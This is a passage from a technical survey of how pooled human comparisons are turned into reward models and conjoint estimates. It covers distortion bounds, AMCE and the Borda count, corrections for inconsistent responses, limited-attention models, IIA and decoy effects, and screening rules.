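An angle of 0 degrees means the relative weights are exactly right, and 90 degrees means they are unrelated to the true ones. If pairs differed equally in every direction, a model at 63 degrees would disagree with the true weights on 35 percent of them. It actually disagreed on 12 percent, so much of the error is probably in the weights of features that seldom decide between these answers. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas by multiplying their variance by 12, disagreement rose to 18 percent for the usual fit and 11 percent for the sign estimator.

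The sign estimator also beat a latent class model that had data on which persona made each choice. With two classes, that model improved on the usual fit, but with three or five it got worse. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicted preferences better than the usual fit and several models of separate groups.

The method has three drawbacks. Finding the best weights exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers replace the all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. In theory, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The estimator also recovers only the direction of the average weights, not their size, so developers have to set the strength of policy training some other way.

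It also doesn't fix the problem in the opening example. With 70 percent of users at +1 and 30 percent at −5, the deviations from the average are lopsided. The joke wins 51 percent of comparisons, so a method that follows the majority of choices in each pair will choose it.

### What single comparisons can't reveal

No other method would reliably fix such cases using the same kind of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns utilities from pooled comparisons will, for some population, rank options differently from average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss in average utility can be.

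They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that the logit formula, applied to k times the difference in utility, gives the probability of each choice. A larger k makes choices more consistent. Suppose k = 5, and 19.9 percent of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. Against any other answer, A wins 99 percent of the time in the first group and 38 percent in the second, which comes to 50 percent overall. Every pair of other answers also splits evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them.

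Answer A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, so A is about two and a half times as good. But if each person makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses no matter which answer is A. So with 100 answers to choose from, no method could do better than guessing which one is best.

The *distortion* of a method is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

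(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

The expression equals 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5, and 5.0 when k is 10. It measures how much the logit curve bends by dividing its slope at a tie by its average slope up to the largest possible difference in utility. If the curve were a straight line, each vote share would be proportional to the average difference in utility. Noisy choices come close to this because they fall on the nearly straight part of the curve. Very consistent choices show which answer people prefer but not by how much.

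Several comparisons per person could in principle reveal more, since they show which choices go together. But the bound still holds for a wide class of methods, including the usual ones. It applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses head to head against every other answer.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other allowed policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. It does this without fitting a reward. When k is large, the worst case for a pooled reward model is at least about twice as bad, even if nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference model.

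With such a limit, the distortion of a pooled reward can grow exponentially with k. The researchers' example has three answers. Nearly all the comparisons involve the third, but the reference model almost never writes it, so the trained policy effectively must choose between the other two. The reward model scores those two mostly by how often people prefer each one to the third, and it can rank them in the wrong order. Nash learning avoids this because it compares only policies that the limit allows. It would still choose the joke in the opening example, since its guarantee caps the loss in average utility but doesn't eliminate it.

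These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion separately for several groups. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28 percent more utility. Their method, which can choose different coffees for different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It gives every group the same worst-case guarantee simultaneously, even when the groups overlap, and does nearly as well as possible when a group's members share a favourite. But the developer must define the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them.

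### The same argument in political science

Political scientists run conjoint experiments in which people choose between two invented candidates. They usually report the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) of each attribute, which is the change in the probability that a profile is chosen when that attribute changes, averaged over the profile's other attributes, over its opponents and over people. If the researcher varies the attributes independently at random, they can estimate the AMCE without a logit model. For example, the AMCE of being a woman is the share of female profiles that people chose minus the share of male profiles that they chose.

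Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik argued in 2022 that the AMCE is easy to misread because it mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. A positive AMCE needn't mean that most people prefer the attribute. For example, suppose 30 percent of users in the running example put sources first and rank all four cited answers above all four uncited ones. The other 70 percent slightly prefer uncited answers, but only when length and tone are the same.

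| | Share of users | Effect of citations on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Sources come first | 30% | +50 points |
| Uncited preferred, as a tie-breaker | 70% | −12.5 points |
| AMCE | | +6.25 points |

Citations raise an answer's chance of winning, although 70 percent of users would rather not have them.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) accept that the AMCE combines the direction and intensity of preferences, and defend it for that reason. They prove that it aggregates preferences by a generalised version of the Borda count. In an election, it equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, if the voters and candidates in the experiment resemble the real ones. Of 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87 percent studied vote shares or the equivalent for individual voters.

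They also doubt that the share of people who prefer an attribute is the better quantity. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if nothing else differed. This large majority preference would decide almost no votes, because real candidates differ in ways that matter more, so the AMCE of handedness would be close to zero. The share is also very hard to estimate, since a typical experiment has only a handful of relevant choices from each person.

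The AI researchers and the critics of the AMCE object to the same rule, the Borda count, for opposite reasons. In the joke example, a minority with strong preferences has too little influence for the result to match average utility, while in the citation example such a minority outweighs the majority. Both happen because a Borda count measures how strongly someone cares about a feature by how many comparisons it decides. Someone who always puts sources first contributes the maximum of 50 points to the AMCE, however much sources matter to them.

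Bansak and colleagues' argument is stronger when the options differ in many ways, as candidates do. But a developer deciding whether to add citations to an otherwise unchanged answer needs to compare the answer with and without them, and 70 percent of users would choose the one without. A positive AMCE or a positive weight in a pooled reward model would be misleading here.

### Ten years of invented candidates

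In *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 243 candidate choice experiments from 52 countries. In total, 434,079 respondents chose between candidates in 2,176,525 pairs. They report win rates, the share of choices that one type of candidate wins against another. A win rate of 50 percent indicates indifference between the two types.

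When an attribute has two equally common levels, assigned independently at random, the win rate is just the AMCE plus 50 percentage points. In the citation example, an AMCE of 6.25 points corresponds to a win rate of 56.25 percent. With more levels the two measures differ, because the AMCE includes contests against opponents with every level, while a win rate describes one matchup between two types. Each type can combine several attributes. In an earlier research note, *A meta-reanalysis of hypothetical candidate conjoint experiments*, Coppock and Blyth (2024) asked whether a Black woman would beat a white man and found that Black women did slightly better. However, a win rate mixes the direction of preferences with their intensity, just as the AMCE does. In the citation example, cited answers win 56 percent of contests against uncited ones, even though 70 percent of users would choose the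 uncited answer if all else were equal.

Coppock and colleagues found that policy positions and party had much larger effects than race, gender, age or religion. In American studies, respondents generally chose a candidate from their own party over one who resembled them demographically. But when party and policy conflicted, they typically chose the candidate who shared their views over the one from their own party.

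Most attributes also had smaller effects in experiments that showed the candidates' policies. One possible reason is that people use a candidate's party or background to guess at policies, and stop guessing once they can read them. But effects can shrink even if nobody is guessing. Suppose being local is worth 0.5 to every voter. A local candidate then wins 62 percent of contests against an otherwise identical outsider. If each candidate is also randomly given one of two policies, and every voter values the better policy at 3 more than the other, the local candidate's win rate falls to 57 percent, because voters choose mainly on policy when the candidates' policies differ. Voters still care about local roots as much as before, and a logit model that included policy would still estimate a part-worth of 0.5 for being local.

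A feature's win rate among AI answers similarly depends on how else the answers differ. Longer answers might win 62 percent of comparisons when both answers are equally accurate, but fewer when accuracy also differs and annotators can see which answer is right.

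## Does an even split of votes mean two options are equally good?

Suppose 200 annotators compare two answers to a question about a tax return, and each answer gets 100 votes. A logit model fitted to these votes gives the two answers the same score. Equal scores are right if the answers are about equally good, but the votes would also look like this in three other situations. Half the annotators may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. The annotators may all be clicking at random to finish sooner. Or one answer may contain a costly mistake that nobody noticed.

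A developer should respond differently in each case, by using either answer, personalising the assistant, finding better annotators, or helping annotators spot mistakes. More votes of the same kind would only confirm that the split is even, so the developer needs other data to tell the cases apart.

| Cause of the even split | When the same people judge the pair again | Another sign |
|---|---|---|
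| Nearly equal value | They repeat their answer about half the time | The split stays even when they take more care |
| Firm disagreement | They nearly always repeat their answer | Their other choices predict which side they take |
| Careless answers | They repeat their answer about half the time | They also contradict themselves on easy pairs |
| Unnoticed difference | They repeat their answer about half the time | The split moves when someone points the difference out |

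The middle column can be misleading. If no annotators notice the mistake in the tax answer, they may choose by tone instead. Those who like a warm tone and those who like a plain one will then give the same answers when asked again, so the split will look like firm disagreement even though everyone missed the mistake.

### Asking the same question twice

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published political science experiments with new respondents. After five choices between two profiles, respondents saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average they chose the same profile 77 percent of the time, ranging from 73.0 to 80.7 percent across the experiments. Random clicking would give 50 percent. All of these respondents had passed an attention check, and the researchers found little evidence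 that inattention explained the changed answers. None of the 9,472 people in their 13 surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

The researchers use the repeats to correct the results. They assume that each person has a definite preference in every pair but reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

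If agreement is 75 percent, τ is about 0.15. Errors of this kind pull every vote share towards 50 percent and every AMCE towards zero. To undo this, the analyst calculates

corrected share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

With agreement at 75 percent, the correction raises an observed share of 60 percent to 64 percent, and an AMCE of 10 points to 14. But an observed share of 50 percent stays at 50 percent for any τ below one half, so the correction can't reveal a preference hidden by an even split. If people repeat their answers only half the time, τ is one half and the formula divides zero by zero.

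The correction also depends on treating every contradiction as a mistake. In a random utility model, someone who picks an option 85 percent of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give the same answer both times in 74.5 percent of cases, without making any mistakes. That is close to the rate the researchers observed. If people are just as changeable when they vote or shop, the uncorrected figures may predict their behaviour better.

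The correction matters most for comparing groups, because some groups contradict themselves more than others. In many of the studies, younger, non-white and male respondents were less consistent. Of the thousands of differences calculated between subgroups, the correction widened about 82 percent, narrowed about 12 percent and reversed about 5 percent. In one study of attitudes to migrants, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

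Consistency varied much less between pairs of profiles than between people. Clayton and colleagues measured consistency for 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples. If some pairs were harder than others, the same pairs should have produced more contradictions in both samples. The correlation between samples was only 0.23, which could easily have been chance, compared with 0.85 for types of respondent. The low correlation for pairs is surprising under a logit model, in which people contradict themselves most when two options are nearly tied. One explanation is that the same pair can be a near-tie for one person and an easy choice for another, so differences between pairs would average out across people.

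Conjoint questions seem harder to answer consistently than direct ones. When respondents took the same survey twice, about a week apart, they repeated 79.5 percent of their conjoint choices and 87 to 97 percent of their answers to direct questions about party and policy.

An analyst can estimate consistency even from an old dataset with no repeated questions. People's choices in two tasks agree more often when fewer attributes differ between the tasks, so the analyst can fit a line to this pattern and extend it to zero differences. In all eight studies, the result was close to the estimate from actual repeats.

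### Different tastes or different noise?

Researchers often want to know whether two groups value different things or one group just answers less consistently. Swait and Louviere published the standard test in 1993. As in the comparison of ratings with choices, the analyst checks whether one joint model with a noise multiplier fits nearly as well as two separate ones. The test statistic is

2 × (sum of the two separate log-likelihoods − joint log-likelihood)

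A log-likelihood measures how well a model fits, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. With three part-worths, the statistic exceeds 5.99 only about 5 percent of the time if the groups have the same tastes. If the statistic is below 5.99, the analyst sets the multiplier to 1 and checks whether the fit gets worse. If it does, the groups differ in noise.

Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, applied the test to people choosing flats around two Japanese cities, Kobe and Yokohama. The log-likelihoods were −307.37 and −1,002.04 for the separate models and −1,367.88 for the joint model, giving a test statistic of 116.94. A difference in noise therefore couldn't fully explain how the two groups' choices differed. But a different test found no reliable difference in what people would pay for cleaner air, the figure Ohdoko wanted to transfer from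 one city to the other. Two groups can fail the overall test because they disagree about something irrelevant to the decision.

If tastes differ, the test can't then compare noise. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* describes a choice experiment in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The researchers found that preferences differed between the countries, so they couldn't test for a difference in noise and fitted separate models.

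The same approach can show whether long surveys tire people. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes a version that compares scale across three successive batches of questions. If scale falls towards the end, people are probably getting tired, and if it rises, they are probably learning. Clayton and colleagues cite several studies in which more questions or more attributes added little to the burden on respondents. In their own surveys, people made two sets of six choices, and both sets gave similar results. In surveys of about a dozen choices, the extra answers therefore seem to help more than fatigue hurts. This may not hold for annotators who compare long texts all day.

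### Noise that varies from person to person

To use the Swait–Louviere test, the analyst has to define the groups in advance. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to estimate differences in noise without any groups. In a simple version of their model,

part-worths of person n = σₙ × (average part-worths + personal deviations)

The multiplier σₙ is always positive. A large σₙ makes all of a person's part-worths large, so their choices are consistent, and a small one makes their choices look random. The full model also lets σₙ affect the personal deviations less than the averages.

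They fitted several models to ten choice experiments, on subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. In all ten, a model with varying σₙ scored better than a mixed logit with normally distributed part-worths on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The new model better described people who almost always decide by one attribute and people who choose almost at random.

Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that σₙ doesn't measure consistency, so an analyst can't rely on it to find careless respondents. If all of one respondent's part-worths are four times another's, the model can give the first respondent a σₙ four times as large. But that respondent may care four times as much about every feature rather than choose more consistently, and an analyst can't tell which from choices alone.

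*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives the example of households buying efficient appliances. Households that respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which creates a positive correlation between the two part-worths. Households that dislike borrowing may want rebates but not loans, which creates a negative correlation. If some households also choose more consistently than others, that adds another positive correlation. An analyst who estimates an overall correlation of 0.3 can't tell how much of it comes from each source.

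A mixed logit with ten part-worths can estimate 45 correlations. The usual version of Fiebig and colleagues' model has a single parameter for all of them, so it picks up any tendency of part-worths to rise and fall together, whatever the cause. Hess and Rose attribute the model's better fit to the more flexible shape of its distribution. That seems right, since their objection follows from the algebra and not from a particular dataset. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that variation in noise and proportional variation in all part-worths are observationally equivalent.

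The objection doesn't apply when analysts link noise to something they have measured, such as a respondent's characteristics or the difficulty of a question. But many studies don't examine noise. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reviewed 28 choice experiments and found that 20 examined differences in taste, but only one examined differences in noise.

### What people look at

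*Attribute non-attendance* means ignoring one or more attributes when choosing. Suppose only 10 percent of annotators check the figures in the tax answers, and they always reject the answer with the mistake. The others split evenly. The correct answer then wins 55 percent of the votes, and a logit model estimates the gap at 0.20. The running example gave the same gap for a warm tone, so the model gives avoiding a serious mistake no more weight than a warm tone.

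An analyst can fit a latent class model in which one class gives an attribute no weight. But that class may include both people who never looked at the attribute and people who looked but didn't care about it. The analyst can distinguish them by drawing people's attention to the attributes and seeing whether their choices change.

*Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* reports such an attempt, in a choice experiment on facilities at livestock markets. Respondents got a reminder partway through, and the researchers used the Swait–Louviere test to compare their choices before and after it. Tastes differed significantly at the 10 percent level, but noise did not differ significantly. The reminder may therefore have changed what people weighed rather than how consistently they answered. But the evidence is weak, and practice could also have changed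 people's later answers.

Response times provide information that choices don't. In *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments*, Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel (2000) used them to adjust the size of the noise in a multinomial probit, a choice model with normally distributed random terms. The model fitted better and predicted holdout choices better, even without response times from the holdout task. Rose and Black (2006), in *Means matter, but variance matter too*, also modelled how response times relate to the spread of people's part-worths. A response time is hard to interpret on its own, though. A quick answer may be careless or easy, and a slow one may mean the person was thinking hard or had been interrupted.

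Eye-tracking shows more directly what people look at. In *Measuring Consumer Preferences Using Conjoint Poker*, Toubia, De Jong and colleagues (2012) compared a game they had designed to collect preferences with ordinary choice tasks, with real consequences for answers in both. Across three experiments, two of which used eye-tracking, the game seemed to make people consider more of the profile information. So non-attendance is partly a result of the task and not a fixed trait of the respondent. But people can look at a feature without giving it any weight, so eye movements can't replace estimated part-worths.

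### A model of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies these ideas to reward models. The choice formula is

P(A over B) = σ(default + attention × (rA − rB))

where σ is again the two-option logit formula. The rewards rA and rB are what a person would give the answers after considering everything relevant. *Attention* is a multiplier of zero or more, and it is small when the difference between the answers is hard to see. The *default* is a tendency to pick one answer for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

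The formula comes from the theory of *rational inattention*, in which people examine their options only as far as seems worth the effort. The multiplier is one divided by the cost of information. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions. In other cases, Xing treats it as a simplified description of how people choose.

With no default, the better answer gets 52.5 percent of the votes when the reward difference is 0.1 and attention is 1, and also when the difference is 2 and attention is 0.05. An ordinary reward model would estimate a difference of 0.1 in both cases. The fitted ranking can therefore be wrong when attention varies between pairs, whereas constant attention would only change the scale of the rewards, not their order.

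Xing demonstrates this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults. The table uses one set of numbers that fits the example:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.50 | 62.2% |

This could happen if B openly states the figure that C gets wrong, while A works it out over several pages. The better answer wins every pair, but a logit model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B above A, with rewards of about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C.

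The Borda count from the previous section explains this. A wins 52.5 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 54.9 percent because its advantage over C is so easy to see. Collecting more votes on the same pairs wouldn't change this. A method that follows the majority in each pair, such as the sign estimator, would rank the three answers correctly here. But it too would fail if a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, outweighed the part of the difference that people noticed.

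#### Why votes can't separate the causes

No statistical method can recover reward, attention and default from votes alone, and the proof is short. Take the logarithm of the observed odds for each pair, choose any rewards and any attention levels, and set

default = observed log-odds − attention × (rA − rB)

The formula then reproduces every vote share exactly. An even split gives observed log-odds of zero, which fits equal rewards with no default, but also a reward difference of 3 with an attention of 0.2 and a default of −0.6. Ruling out defaults determines only the order of the rewards in each compared pair, not the size of the gap, because any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair still fit if the attention levels are chosen to match.

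Even when attention is known and there is no default, low attention makes votes much less informative. Suppose a developer knows the size of the true difference between two answers and wants to identify the better one with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If attention times that difference is 0.1, the developer needs at least 324 votes, according to Xing's lower bound. Halving attention raises this minimum to about 1,300, and at zero attention no number of votes is enough.

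An estimate of how many votes to buy should therefore account for how well annotators can see the difference between the answers. Utility balance is also limited because, under Xing's formula, a pair can be near 50 percent when annotators can't see what distinguishes the answers, and extra votes on such a pair are mostly wasted.

#### Evidence from Chatbot Arena and from rotated bars

If every option has a single score, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the example, that sum is 0.6, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.1. Xing looked for mismatches like this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

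Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 percent of the variation in log-odds unexplained. Random variation in votes would leave 2.5 percent on average, and would reach 4.2 percent less than 1 percent of the time. A single score per model therefore can't explain all the votes, although the misfit is small. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, because chance alone would then produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed 6 percent of the time.

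This doesn't show that limited attention is the cause. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and Xing acknowledges that combining them could produce the same pattern. Users may disagree about which models are best, or one model may be better at code and another at poetry.

The other dataset has a known right answer. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference in closeness affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

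Xing measured, in bits, how much information each kind of data provides. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A single choice gave 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. A response time gave 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little but far more than the choice gave.

People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of improvement on the experiment's scale. Looking longer at a bar may lead people to choose it, or they may look longer at a bar they already favour.

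Xing takes the results as a sign that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people failed to notice. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because its large differences were easy to see and people answered quickly. An annotator who misses a mistake in one of two answers to a tax question may find them equally good and take just as long as on a real tie, or may answer quickly because nothing seems wrong. A better test would compare response times on real ties with those on pairs whose large differences are hard to notice.

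### Remedies in reward learning

Developers of reward models already use some related methods. For HelpSteer2, several annotators compared each pair of responses and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Using several annotators can reveal disagreement, but telling real disagreement from noise requires asking the same person again. Strength of preference is close to a confidence rating, but an annotator who misses a mistake can still be confident.

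In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated votes because collecting new human judgements for existing datasets would cost too much. A language model judged each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers to imitate a group of annotators. The reward model then had to score the chosen response higher by a margin between 0 and 1, based on the votes. A vote of 10 to 0 gave a margin of 1, 8 to 2 gave 0.6, and an even split gave 0.

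To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement was larger on the two datasets the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but these supplied only 50 pairs.

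The method helps a reward model predict how divided people will be, but it doesn't identify why. An even simulated vote produces a margin of zero whether the responses are equally good or one contains a mistake that the simulated judge missed. The test's correct answers are also estimates of how people would vote, so a model could score perfectly and still treat a serious, well-hidden mistake as harmless.

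Xing recommends recording response times or other signs of effort, and giving annotators help that makes important differences easier to see. The conjoint methods suggest an inexpensive way to combine these. A developer could show a sample of pairs to the same annotators twice, then give the evenly split pairs on which they contradict themselves to a second group with more time, expertise or software for checking claims. If this group favors one answer, the original annotators probably missed something. If its votes are also evenly split, the answers are more likely to be equally good, though this group may have missed the same mistake.

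## When do choices not fit any fixed set of utilities?

Half the commuters in a city drive and half take a red bus that is just as fast. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But a logit model gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each one and that the buses' combined share will rise from 50 to 67 percent.

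The mistake comes from a property of the logit called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. The car and the red bus had even odds before the painting, so the model gives them even odds afterwards. Luce originally derived the logit formula from this property (Train 2010, *Logit*). Comparisons between two options can't show the problem directly, because they have no third option. The problem matters when a developer uses scores learned from pairs to predict what people would pick from a longer list.

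### Allowing for similar options

Bierlaire's *Nested logit* traces the mistake to the random terms. If travel time is the only feature in the model, the random terms include comfort, fares and everything else about buses. The two kinds of bus have these factors in common, so their random terms are correlated, but the logit assumes they are independent.

A *nested logit* model puts similar options in a group, or nest. The commuter chooses between the car and the nest of buses, then picks a bus. The utility of the nest is the expected utility of the better bus in it. With equal travel times, this gives

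P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the utilities of the two buses is 1 − λ². When λ is 1, the buses are unrelated and the car gets the logit's 33 percent. When λ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.75 and the car gets 41 percent. As λ approaches 0, the buses become interchangeable and the car gets 50 percent.

Analysts estimate λ from the data. In one of Bierlaire's examples, with 2,544 observations, travellers choose among a non-stop flight, a one-stop flight with a single airline and a one-stop flight with several airlines. The two kinds of one-stop flight form a nest, and the estimated λ is 0.53, which implies a correlation of about 0.72. Twice the gain in log-likelihood over the plain logit is 35.9, far above the 3.84 needed to reject the logit.

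The analyst has to choose the nests, though, and each option can belong to only one. This is awkward for answers, since a short answer with citations resembles both other short answers and other cited answers. A *probit* model avoids the problem by giving the random terms a normal distribution in which any two options can be correlated, but it has more parameters to estimate. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the count for ten options as 65 parameters in a probit and ten in a logit. A probit's choice probabilities also have no simple formula, so software usually has to simulate them.

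Lecture notes from NBER list mixed logit, which lets part-worths vary between people, as a third way around IIA. Suppose that, relative to the car, any bus has a utility of 2 for half the commuters and −2 for the other half. Each person's choices still follow a logit, but the blue paint now raises the buses' share only from 50 to 57 percent, because most people who like buses were already taking one. Market simulators that use each respondent's own part-worths handle this kind of substitution better for the same reason. In a review of the history of conjoint analysis for Sawtooth Software's 2004 conference, Joel Huber counted the simulators' success with it among the field's surprises.

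### Options that make others more attractive

In all of these models, adding an option can never make people choose an existing option more often, a property called *regularity*. Each person's utilities stay the same whatever else is available, so a new option either becomes that person's favourite or leaves their choice unchanged. Regularity is weaker than IIA, and for years nobody had found a violation of it in experiments.

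Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed how adding an option can produce choices that don't fit any fixed set of utilities. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, brands of photographic film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer, for example, was 80 cents cheaper than another but scored 20 points lower on quality. They then added a decoy that was worse than one of the options (the target) but not clearly worse than the other. If the cheap beer was the target, the decoy could be a beer that cost at least as much and scored 10 points lower still. Hardly anyone picks such a beer, but adding it should make the cheap beer more popular.

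The size of this *attraction effect* depended on the comparison. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56 to 53 percent. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. Comparisons between different students gave larger effects. In one, 44 percent chose a certain car without a decoy and 66 percent chose it with one.

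Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for an option they can easily justify, such as one that is clearly better than another. If so, an option should also gain from being in the middle, because a compromise is easy to justify. Suppose users are choosing between a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer, and a 900-word answer is added. A similarity model predicts that the 900-word answer will take choices mainly from the 300-word answer, which is closer to it in length. Simonson's account predicts that the 300-word answer will gain on the 100-word one because it is now the compromise. His experiments with consumer products confirmed this *compromise effect*. Both this effect and the advantage of being clearly better than another option tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

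The attraction effect can appear even when choices have real stakes, so careless answers to hypothetical questions don't fully explain it. Simonson cites two studies that found the effect when people played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money. However, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it typically disappears when people experience the product, for example by tasting a drink. It also disappears when people see even one attribute instead of reading a number, as when a photo shows the quality of a hotel room. Frederick, Lee and Baskin question whether the effect matters much in practice.

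Decoys may do little harm in reward modelling, because annotators read the answers they judge, which is closer to tasting a drink than to comparing two numbers. The risk is probably greater if the screen also shows scores for accuracy and style. A decoy needs a third option, so asking about pairs protects against it, but having annotators rank several answers at once does not. Huber and colleagues suggest either adding a term for dominated options to choice models or using the models only for sets that contain none.

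### Cut-offs

Someone who refuses to read uncited answers isn't trading citations off against length and warmth, but part-worths can still reproduce their choices. If citations are worth 10, length 0.5 and warmth 0.2, a cited answer beats any uncited one, and length and warmth matter only when both answers are cited. Part-worths can also reproduce a *conjunctive* rule, under which an answer must pass several tests at once, provided that at least one answer passes them all.

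No fixed set of part-worths fits a *disjunctive* rule, under which passing any one test is enough. Suppose a user accepts any answer that is cited or short, then picks the warmest of the acceptable ones. Given a cited, short, plain answer and a cited, long, warm one, the user accepts both and picks the warm one, so warmth must be worth more than brevity. If the same two answers have no citations, only the short one is acceptable, so brevity must be worth more than warmth, which contradicts the first choice.

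Even a rule that part-worths can reproduce may lead to bad forecasts. For the user who never reads uncited answers, hierarchical Bayes might shrink the part-worth of citations from 10 to 2 because few others feel so strongly. If each dollar off the monthly price adds 0.1, the model predicts that this user would be equally likely to choose a cited assistant or an uncited one that is $20 cheaper, when in fact they would not choose the uncited one at any price.

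*A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) builds cut-offs into the model. An option that fails a person's screen has no chance of being chosen, and the person chooses among the rest as in an ordinary random utility model. Adaptive choice surveys ask respondents about their screening rules, but this model estimates the rules from choices, together with the part-worths. In a conjoint study of cameras, it classified 92 percent of respondents as screening on at least one attribute. The imitation problem makes that figure uncertain, because a strict screen and a very large part-worth can produce the same answers.

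Tests of whether such models predict better have had mixed results. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) compared additive models with one in which people go through features in order of priority and stop at the first that separates the options. The priority model predicted new choices of smartphones and computers at least as well as the additive models for most respondents. But *Compensatory versus Noncompensatory Models for Predicting Consumer Preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) found that additive conjoint analysis predicted better overall, although the priority model fitted a considerable minority of people better. A company therefore has little reason to abandon part-worths when forecasting market shares, but it has good reason to look for cut-offs if it wants to know whether a discount could win over a particular group.

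### More levels, more importance

Analysts often report an attribute's *importance*, which is the gap between its best and worst part-worths divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. If citations are worth 1.0 and the move from short to long is worth 0.5, length has an importance of 33 percent. Adding medium lengths between short and long shouldn't change this percentage.

It does change if the analyst runs a regression on rankings. This person ranks every cited answer above every uncited one, and longer answers above shorter ones within each group. Give the lowest answer 1 point, the next 2 and so on:

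| Number of lengths | Average gap, cited to uncited | Average gap, longest to shortest | Importance of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 43% |

The person's values are the same in every row. The extra lengths put more ranks between the longest and shortest answers, and the regression treats every rank as an equal step in utility.

The *number-of-levels effect* has been of a similar size in real studies. Wittink and colleagues found in the 1980s that the importance of price rose by about seven percentage points when they used five prices instead of three over the same range. Arithmetic may not fully explain this, since another price level may also draw people's attention to price, as Huber and colleagues mention, citing work by Currim, Weinberg and Wittink. The usual precaution is to give the attributes similar numbers of levels. A conjoint analyst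 can do this easily, but a developer who samples answers from a language model has less control, because an answer's length can take hundreds of values while the answer either cites a source or doesn't.

### Why adding up part-worths often works anyway

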